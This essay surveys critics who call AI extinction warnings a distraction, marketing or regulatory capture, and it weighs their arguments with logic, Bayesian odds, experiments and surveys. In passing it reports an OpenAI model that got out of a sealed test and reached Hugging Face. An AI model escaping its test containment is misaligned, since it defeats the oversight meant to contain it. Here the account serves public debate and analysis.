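# Distraction, hype and regulatory capture: arguments that dismiss AI extinction risk because of its effects

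## What the critics object to, and when effects or motives bear on truth

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, though in public debate the phrase mostly means extinction. A number of AI researchers and the heads of several companies that build AI systems consider it a serious possibility. Some critics dispute their evidence, and many also object to the warnings because of their effects or whom they serve. These critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and surveillance. They also argue that it makes the companies' products seem more powerful than they are and helps large firms obtain rules that hurt their rivals.

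The dispute involves three separate questions: whether the risk is real, whether talking about it does harm, and whether the people who warn of it are credible. Answering one may not help answer the others, and much of the disagreement comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

### The two statements of 2023

The dispute predates ChatGPT, but two short texts from 2023 made it public. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model.

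The letter does not use the word "extinction". In one paragraph, the institute asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Its demands were also mixed, ranging from new regulators to watermarks for synthetic media. Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, reported more than 1,200 signatories within a day or so, including Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. The institute later counted 31,810. The letter cited a well-known critique of language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose authors promptly complained of "fearmongering and AI hype".

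For a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed, and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried*. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none of these had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, as Struckman and Kupiec admit, but it is enough to show that a signature on the pause letter can't be counted as agreement that AI poses a risk of extinction.

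The second text left less room for that. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories that day. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman). It also listed professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta signed. The center added that the harms people already suffer from AI need attention.

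Objections came the same day. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker added that it distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". That remark holds two of the three objections:

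- Distraction: attention to extinction takes attention, money or regulatory effort away from present harms.
- Marketing: a warning that a product might end the world advertises the product's power. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that feeds such inflated claims is criti-hype.
- Regulatory capture: large firms use the fear of extinction to obtain rules that suit them, a charge that the computer scientist Andrew Ng pressed in a 2023 interview. Capture in general, as *Brainrot* (2026) defines it, is the turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of particular groups, often the regulated industry.

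Critics still make all three arguments. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (November 2026) contains each of them: alarm diverts attention from documented harms, gives a rationale for more corporate investment, and supports regulation that entrenches those who already hold power.

### Two fallacies, and what they leave standing

A quick reply to these arguments is that a claim can be true no matter who profits from it or what effects it has. People who reply this way are accusing the critics of mistakes that philosophers have named.

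An appeal to consequences judges a factual claim true or false by whether believing it has good or bad effects. The reference site Fallacy Files distinguishes it from two sound arguments that resemble it. People may fairly reject a plan because it would turn out badly, since a plan is neither true nor false. They may also reject a proposition because it logically implies something false. The entry *Fallacies* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction for threats. A threat of eviction gives a tenant a reason to join a demonstration, but no reason to believe that some candidate is the best one for office.

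*The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward 2010) quotes Abraham Kaplan's definition of the genetic fallacy as "judging the truth of an assertion on the basis of its source" when one should look to the evidence or argument for it. The definition relies on a distinction, which Hans Reichenbach made standard in 1938, between how someone came to hold a belief and what justifies it. Ward thinks the two can overlap. For example, a clunking noise can both cause a driver to believe that the car needs servicing and justify that belief.

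So origins sometimes matter, and two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy show roughly when. Suppose a plan for a shopping centre came from the landowner next door, who is likely to profit. Someone can ask the planning commission to verify the plan's merits independently without committing a fallacy. But someone who says that a councilman's case for a convention centre "can't be any good" because he stands to gain does commit one, because they treat his interest as a refutation of his case.

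### Four arguments that sound alike

Take a remark like "extinction talk only helps the companies". It could be shorthand for any of these:

- (a) Belief in the risk does harm, so the risk is not real.
- (b) Talk about the risk does harm, so people should talk about it less.
- (c) The person who warns stands to gain, so the warning should count for less.
- (d) The risk is negligible on other grounds, and talk about it does harm as well.

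Only (a) is an appeal to consequences, and named critics who argue that way are hard to find. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski came fairly close in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016). He described visitors in funny robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO is coming. Taking the "inside view" means weighing their case on its merits, while taking the "outside view" means concluding from the robes and the remote compound that they are a cult. He said that even listeners who find the arguments for AI risk persuasive should hesitate, because there is "something unpleasant about AI alarmism as a cultural phenomenon". But he also made several arguments on the substance, including that great intelligence confers less power than people assume, which he illustrated by saying that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier.

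*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, contains a purer example. A single chain, from one speaker, ends in the claim that talk of existential risk reflects male status anxiety and not an objective assessment. If nothing else supports that conclusion, the argument is a genetic fallacy.

Most of the distraction literature argues (b). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from press articles and blog posts. The reconstruction starts with four alleged effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives who favour self-regulation, companies framing public discussion around future risks, and legislation aimed at future systems. It then adds the premise that these effects distract from the harm AI does today, and concludes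 that extinction talk is a distraction. None of these claims bears on whether the risk is real.

The distraction argument does need the causal premise that less talk of extinction would mean more attention to present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes that premise as contested. The argument also needs a judgement about whether the talk is worth the attention it takes. Even if it does take some attention from present harms, that judgement depends on how likely extinction is and on whether talking about it makes it less likely. The judgement is easy for a critic who puts the risk near zero, but harder for one who puts it at 5%. The argument therefore needs an answer to the dispute over probability that it seemed to avoid.

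Argument (c) is about trust. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, combined it with (b) in a tweet that Goudarzi reprinted, writing that "AI bros" cry monster to distract everyone from data theft and energy use. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, combined it with (d). She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the pause letter treats "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and so spreads a narrative that benefits the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

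Several of the best-known critics hold (d), so it would be unfair to charge them with a fallacy. Alex Hanna, of DAIR, and Bender make the distraction and hype charges in their Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They also give a reason to think the danger imaginary, which is that language models produce fluent text but "have no understanding" of what it means, and cannot reason. Bender has since added, in a National Geographic article that the Tech Policy Lab summarised in 2026, that "AI" does not name a coherent set of technologies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told El País in 2024 that the claim of a runaway system destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", before she complained that it takes the focus off more important things. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that neither recursive self-improvement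 nor strategic misalignment had appeared after sixty years. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, based his doubts on coding models that struggled with anything beyond simple demos.

These grounds vary in quality. Newport's description of coding models is out of date, and an argument based on what has not yet appeared gets weaker each time something on the list does. Hanna and Bender's point about understanding does not by itself answer the Future of Life Institute, which says the danger lies in what a system can do, whatever it feels or understands. A critic must still show that a system without understanding could not be competent enough to do great damage. But these arguments are about the technology, so the way to answer them is with evidence about it.

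### How much a motive should subtract

That leaves the question of how far to discount a warning from someone who gains by it. Logic textbooks often sort arguments into valid and fallacious, which is too coarse here. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, treat the strength of an argument as a matter of degree and measure it with Bayes' theorem. In its simplest form the theorem reads:

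posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a listener gives a claim before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after hearing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is a warning, so the ratio is the chance that the speaker would give it if the risk were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the risk were not real.

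Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that AI poses a real risk of extinction. An independent expert with no financial stake would warn in 60% of cases if the risk were real and in 20% if it were not. The expert's warning is three times as likely if the risk is real, so it raises the odds to 3 to 19 and the probability to 3/22, or about 13.6%. An executive whose company's share price rises with every warning would warn in 90% of cases whether or not the risk were real. The executive's warning is equally likely either way, so the listener stays at 5%. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

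| Speaker | Warns if risk is real | Warns if it is not | Ratio | Listener moves from 5% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 60% | 20% | 3 | 13.6% |
| Gains something, but still partly guided by the facts | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| Would warn regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% |
| Would hush up a real danger | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 2.6% |

A motive to warn can make the testimony worthless as evidence, but it cannot by itself lower the listener's estimate below 5%. For that, the speaker would have to be more likely to warn if the danger is unreal than if it is real, as in the bottom row. A cynic could argue that a firm that knew its product was lethal would keep quiet, so a firm that warns of the danger must think it fanciful. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their industries. But the same history can support the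 opposite inference, since an executive who warns is then departing from industry practice, and that would put the ratio above 1. Choosing between these readings requires evidence about how AI firms behave.

The listener also has to set the discount separately for each person. It may be large for the chief executives who signed the extinction statement. It should be much smaller for Hinton, who said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, and for Alan Robock, a climate scientist. (Robock's likelihood ratio may be close to 1 anyway, because expertise in climate has little bearing on AI.) The listener also can't simply multiply the signatories' ratios together. Two independent experts with a ratio of 3 each would raise a 5% estimate to about 32%, but people who read the same books and talk to one another are not independent,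 so 350 of them provide far less evidence than 350 separate judgements would. A signature on the pause letter barely changes the listener's estimate, because so many people signed it for other reasons.

All of this concerns testimony, where the listener takes someone's word, rather than arguments, which a listener can check. Risto Uuk, second author of the paper that finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to read the paper carefully, but a poor reason to skip its premises. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, states the principle that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once a listener has heard and weighed the reasons, it matters little whether the speaker looked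 like a crank.

Cegłowski had anticipated something like this. He used to drive home through dark woods in Vermont listening to late-night radio about UFOs, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He reasoned that someone so easily persuaded cannot rely on weighing arguments and does better to look at who is making them. Most people are in a similar position with a technical dispute about machine intelligence, so for them the speaker's motives remain relevant even after they have heard the arguments.

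## The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The distraction argument took its present shape within days of the pause letter. On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose "Stochastic Parrots" paper the letter had cited, replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (quoted in Axbom 2023), and they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* listed the harms they had in mind as the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

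They also worried that talk of powerful digital minds makes the software sound responsible for harm, when the companies that build it are responsible. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, made the same complaint about reports that an OpenAI model had "gone rogue" when it got out of a sealed test and reached the data platform Hugging Face. Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that OpenAI had run the test with the usual safeguards off and had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet.

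Most other versions are about regulators. Sarah Myers West said in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that hypothetical risks distract from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". In a June 2023 editorial, Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors thought such talk spurs nations to race each other, which brings technology firms investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also thought it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

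In their Scientific American essay of August 2023, Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The real harms they listed included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI kills us all. Answers ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna suspect that powerful people like the number because it lets them feel like heroes while ignoring threats to actual people. They give the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 because a facial recognition search had wrongly matched his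 driver's licence photo to a thief on video.

This was a serious harm, but it happened three years before the pause letter, so the letter can't have caused it. To support the distraction argument, a critic would have to show that governments would have restricted police use of such software sooner, or more strictly, if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

### A fixed supply of attention

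*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema in 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how the distraction is supposed to work. It argues that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and money spent on one thing isn't available for another. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a society tends to focus on a few topics at a time. Making extinction "a global priority", as the Center for AI Safety's statement asked, would take attention and resources away from workers, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decision systems.

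Richards and colleagues add that some rules conflict with each other. Limits on the open release of models make sense to someone who fears an uncontrollable system, but they may hamper efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies. This is a better example than most in the literature because the conflict would persist even if everyone had unlimited time. Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction to stop, and they think most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere.

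They also claim that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Finite attention alone doesn't support this asymmetry, since attention can be diverted in either direction. They need the further claim that work on present problems, such as manipulation by AI systems, also protects against the distant ones. It may do so for some routes to catastrophe, but they don't show that it does for all.

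A second difficulty is that total public attention to AI isn't fixed. Suppose AI gets 100 units of attention, with 10 going to extinction and 90 to present harms, and warnings then raise extinction's share to 30%. If the total stays at 100, attention to present harms falls to 70 units. If the warnings also bring in new listeners and the total rises to 140, present harms get 98 units. With these made-up shares, the total has to grow by about 29% for present harms to keep their 90 units.

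The extra attention must come from somewhere, and Richards and colleagues also expect it to come from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. In a chapter that Eye magazine quotes, Bender and Hanna make the related complaint that people who say they care about humanity's future ought to be working to decarbonise. These worries are fair, but they compete with the original one, because an hour that a legislator takes from climate policy doesn't reduce the time spent on facial recognition.

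Critics were still making the argument in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the news. Ball cited the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's view that extinction claims may provide a smokescreen for real dangers, "whether intentionally or not". Ball thought Coxon was acting in good faith, so his version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), arguing that a decade of doom talk has made matters worse by making AI companies richer and more powerful.

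### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as starting from four alleged effects of extinction talk. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms if it occurred.

| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not established; money could go to both kinds of problem |
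| Executives dominate policy debate and favour self-regulation | Partly; academics and civil society take part too | Unlikely; executives already had power and resources | It could |
| Companies frame debate around future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful | It could, if they played down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future systems | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

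So the causal claims are the weakest part of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues also reject the general premise that the four effects, if real, would amount to distraction. They argue that attention isn't always zero-sum. They concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up training data first, while someone worried about extinction might think that useless.

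Some of their evidence is thin. To show that companies care about present harms, they cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That is only one incident, and it had publicly embarrassed the company. On legislation, they point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But legislators had already spent time on the vetoed bill, and the critics say legislators' time is scarce. It may also matter that Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute. Still, the main finding is that nobody has produced evidence for the causal links, and a critic could refute it by producing some.

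### What happens when people read doom headlines

The best evidence so far comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and filed their hypotheses in advance. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

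Each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate risks such as bias, and a third's about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not drive the results. They then focused on three measures:

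- *Capability*: how likely participants thought it that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem.
- *Likelihood*: how likely they thought it that the problem would occur within ten years.
- *Impact*: how significant it would be if it did occur.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. They did not lower capability ratings for immediate risks. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in Study 1 and by less in Study 3, where the increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate risks above existential ones on capability and likelihood.

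One result in Study 2 is an exception and matches what the distraction hypothesis predicts. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. Taken alone, the difference would be clearly significant. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, some results will look striking by chance. After they corrected for this, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

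Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the result than a margin of a thousandth, which doesn't justify dismissing it. Hoes and Gilardi designed this larger experiment partly to replicate the earlier ones, and it found a difference of +0.11, with an adjusted P value of 0.67. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42 points but leaves a fall of a tenth of a point possible. Study 3 also had no British participants, so it can't rule out that the effect in Study 2 came from the British half.

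The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. The experiments tested the effect of reading five headlines in one sitting, not years of coverage. None of the three measures was about blame, so the experiments do not address the complaint that extinction talk shifts responsibility from companies to machines.

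### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

A more basic limitation is that survey participants can rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. A committee chair who spends a hearing on extinction can't spend the same hours on wage theft, and foundations and editors face similar choices with money and space. Critics such as Myers West were talking about people in those positions, and a survey of the public can't show how they divide their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the September 2026 review, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

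Swoboda and colleagues' evidence about institutions is mostly from 2023 and is suggestive at best. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after that spring's wave of coverage of extinction risk than before it.

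The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, however, is evidence for the claim. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation, which is plausible, since those problems vary more by country.

The analyst who compiled most of these figures thought no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Grants take months to arrange, so money awarded in August may reflect decisions made before the warnings. A statistical model of the search data associated interest in existential risk with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, but this result depends on the assumption that no unmeasured factor was driving several kinds of search at once, which the analyst admitted was unlikely. The most important comparison,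 with what would have happened without the talk of extinction, is also missing. Funding for work on present harms rose while interest in AI of every kind was soaring, and it might have risen faster without that talk.

Later events offer a better test. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. If extinction risk and present harms compete for officials' time, hearings, enforcement actions and budgets for present harms should have grown more after the summit than earlier trends would predict, which a researcher could check. The summit is also evidence against the idea that extinction risk can't be removed from the agenda once it is there.

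### How improbable a catastrophe must be before people may ignore it

If extinction talk does distract somewhat from present harms, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives a reason to accept that distraction. Price, a philosopher, starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to be having. Managers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, broke it in 1986. Under pressure from NASA, they overruled their own engineers, who had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail.

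Price takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction. On this view, people who want to set the concern aside carry most of the burden of proof, and he thinks Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to meet it. He would also prefer regulators to address both kinds of risk together.

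The usual objection is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger promises you an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. You don't believe him, but if the promised reward is big enough, even a minute chance of it outweighs the loss of the wallet, so you hand it over. By the same reasoning, anyone could stop any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Richards and colleagues similarly compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which any nonzero chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite loss. They ask why people who accept this reasoning don't want to bomb data centres.

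Price replies that the objection applies to tiny probabilities, and the ones that experts give for AI are "very far from tiny". Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as human extinction. The argument also works with a finite loss, such as eight billion deaths. Ball, who wrote that one Anthropic researcher's estimate seemed "plucked out of thin air", would say that such probabilities have no basis. That may be so, but then it isn't obvious what basis anyone has for saying one in ten million.

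### What the talk costs and what it buys

Price's rule is about when to take a risk seriously. Whether to spend public attention on it is a separate decision, which also depends on what the attention costs and what it achieves. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the talk, *L* the number of lives a catastrophe would take, and *r* the fraction by which attention reduces the risk. Let *D* be the cost of the distraction, also in lives. On average the talk saves *p* × *r* × *L* lives, so it pays when

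*p* > *D* / (*rL*)

As an illustration, suppose that distraction delays protective laws, causing 10,000 deaths, and that attention cuts the extinction risk by 1% of its size (from 5% to 4.95%, say). If *L* is 8 billion, then *rL* is 80 million, and extinction talk is expected to save more lives than it loses if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000.

| Cost of distraction (*D*) | Cut in the risk (*r*) | The talk pays if the probability exceeds |
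|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lives | 1% | 0.0125% |
| 10,000 lives | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| 1 million lives | 1% | 1.25% |
| 1 million lives | 0.01% | never (the formula gives 125%) |
| Any cost | Zero or negative | never |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% should favour the talk in the first three rows. Someone who puts it at one in a million should oppose it in all of them, even though one in a million is well above Price's bar. These two people could agree about how much distraction there is and still disagree about whether to accept it. So the distraction argument depends on how likely extinction is, and many critics do try to assess that. Richards and colleagues, for example, spend much of their essay arguing that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely.

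Sums like this are open to reasonable objections. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) warns that mathematical language in moral and political arguments "masks our ignorance and uncertainty about the future". Wrongful arrests and deepfakes are hard to convert into a number of lives. A total also hides who is harmed, which was part of Margaret Mitchell's point when she told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". These are reasons to distrust any particular threshold, but the conclusion still depends on *p*, because even a critic who rejects the arithmetic must judge whether the danger is large enough to justify the trade-off.

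The critics could still be right in one case, shown in the last row, where extinction talk does not reduce the danger. If the talk has no effect on the danger, any distraction makes it harmful on balance. If it increases the danger, *r* is negative, and the talk does more damage the more likely catastrophe is. With *p* at 5% and *r* at −0.1%, it would cause 400,000 deaths on average, before counting any harm from distraction. A critic who could establish this would not need an estimate of *p*, and those who fear extinction most would have the most reason to listen.

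This is roughly Marcus's position. He argues that the warnings have enriched the companies building the most advanced systems, and that the safety research "Doomers" have sponsored has not produced a working solution to the core problem. The second point is weaker than it looks, because attention could reduce the risk a little without solving the core problem. If *p* is 5% and *D* is 10,000 lives, cutting the risk by one part in 40,000 would be enough. But an effect that small is very hard to detect, and nobody can be sure it is positive. A great deal therefore depends on Marcus's first point. His evidence is that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone warns that AI will kill everyone, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is enough to explain the investment.

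## The claim that extinction warnings are marketing

Marcus's complaint that doom talk makes AI companies richer assumes that a warning about a product can also advertise it. Supposedly, when a company or one of its employees says that the company's AI might kill everyone, listeners infer that the AI must be very capable. The press covers the warning, and customers assume that the AI can manage their own, smaller jobs. As the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) put it in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Investors are supposed to conclude that such a powerful product will make a lot of money.

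Warning that a product is dangerous wouldn't help sell most products. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. He finds the idea absurd and accuses AI companies of doing the same thing, which he calls "doom trolling". But nobody would buy a truck because it might catch fire, since that doesn't make it better at hauling. The marketing argument assumes that the abilities that make AI dangerous are also the ones customers pay for. That is plausible for skills like planning and writing code, but a warning could still put off more customers than it attracts.

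### Criti-hype before and after Coxon

Lee Vinsel, of Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mostly thinking of academics and journalists who believed what companies said about their own technology and disagreed only about whether it would turn out well. Such critics may have nothing to sell, but Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about the essay, applied the charge to people who do, describing talk of ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something".

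The charge resurged after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." One of his posts, reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), had 24 million views within two days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who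 had left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Richard Seymour replied in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that this was criti-hype, on the logic that a technology that could end humanity must also deserve enormous investment. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Serazio likewise thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Jones is less charitable in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), pointing out that companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage. Yet he calls the existential threat "very real", citing bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. He also complains that constant exaggeration will stop people from listening.

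These writers make two different accusations. One is that executives say things they don't believe because it helps sales. The other is that the speakers are sincere, but their warnings help sales anyway. Deceit would be a reason to discount the speaker's testimony. A sincere warning that helps sales may be worth as much as any other. Sincerity doesn't rule out bias, though, because a company that sells powerful AI will tend to hire people who already expect AI to be powerful.

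### Whether the speakers believe it

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and speak more frankly in private. This is some evidence against the marketing claim, since someone using fear to sell would presumably do the opposite. Coxon is only one witness, but the blogger Scott Alexander writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that leaving Anthropic probably cost him millions of dollars in shares.

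Alexander thinks the accusation of deceit is plainly false. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

His main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. The previous survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, shows how reliable such figures are. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of about 15%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10%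 chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. On the simplest wording, the median was 5%, but a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those of a far more worried Harvard audience.

With a response rate that low, worried researchers might have been keener to reply. However, Grace's invitation did not mention risk, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%. Even if everyone who didn't reply thinks the risk is zero, the share of researchers giving at least 10% would be between 6% and 8%, or about a thousand people, in universities as well as companies. That is enough for Alexander's argument, which requires only a substantial number of worried outsiders. His claim that they are "just as concerned"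 is harder to establish, because AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% in both industry and academia, but the two medians could still differ.

The median was already at least 5% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and both public statements of 2023, which makes it less likely that academics caught the worry from the companies. There are other reasons to be cautious about the figure. Permanent disempowerment is not the same as extinction, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that framing a question this way promotes the idea it asks about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that the experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. A defender would say that the others worry more because they know more, while a critic would suspect that a persuasive subculture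 had influenced them. Academics who study AI also benefit when the subject seems momentous, though less directly than shareholders do.

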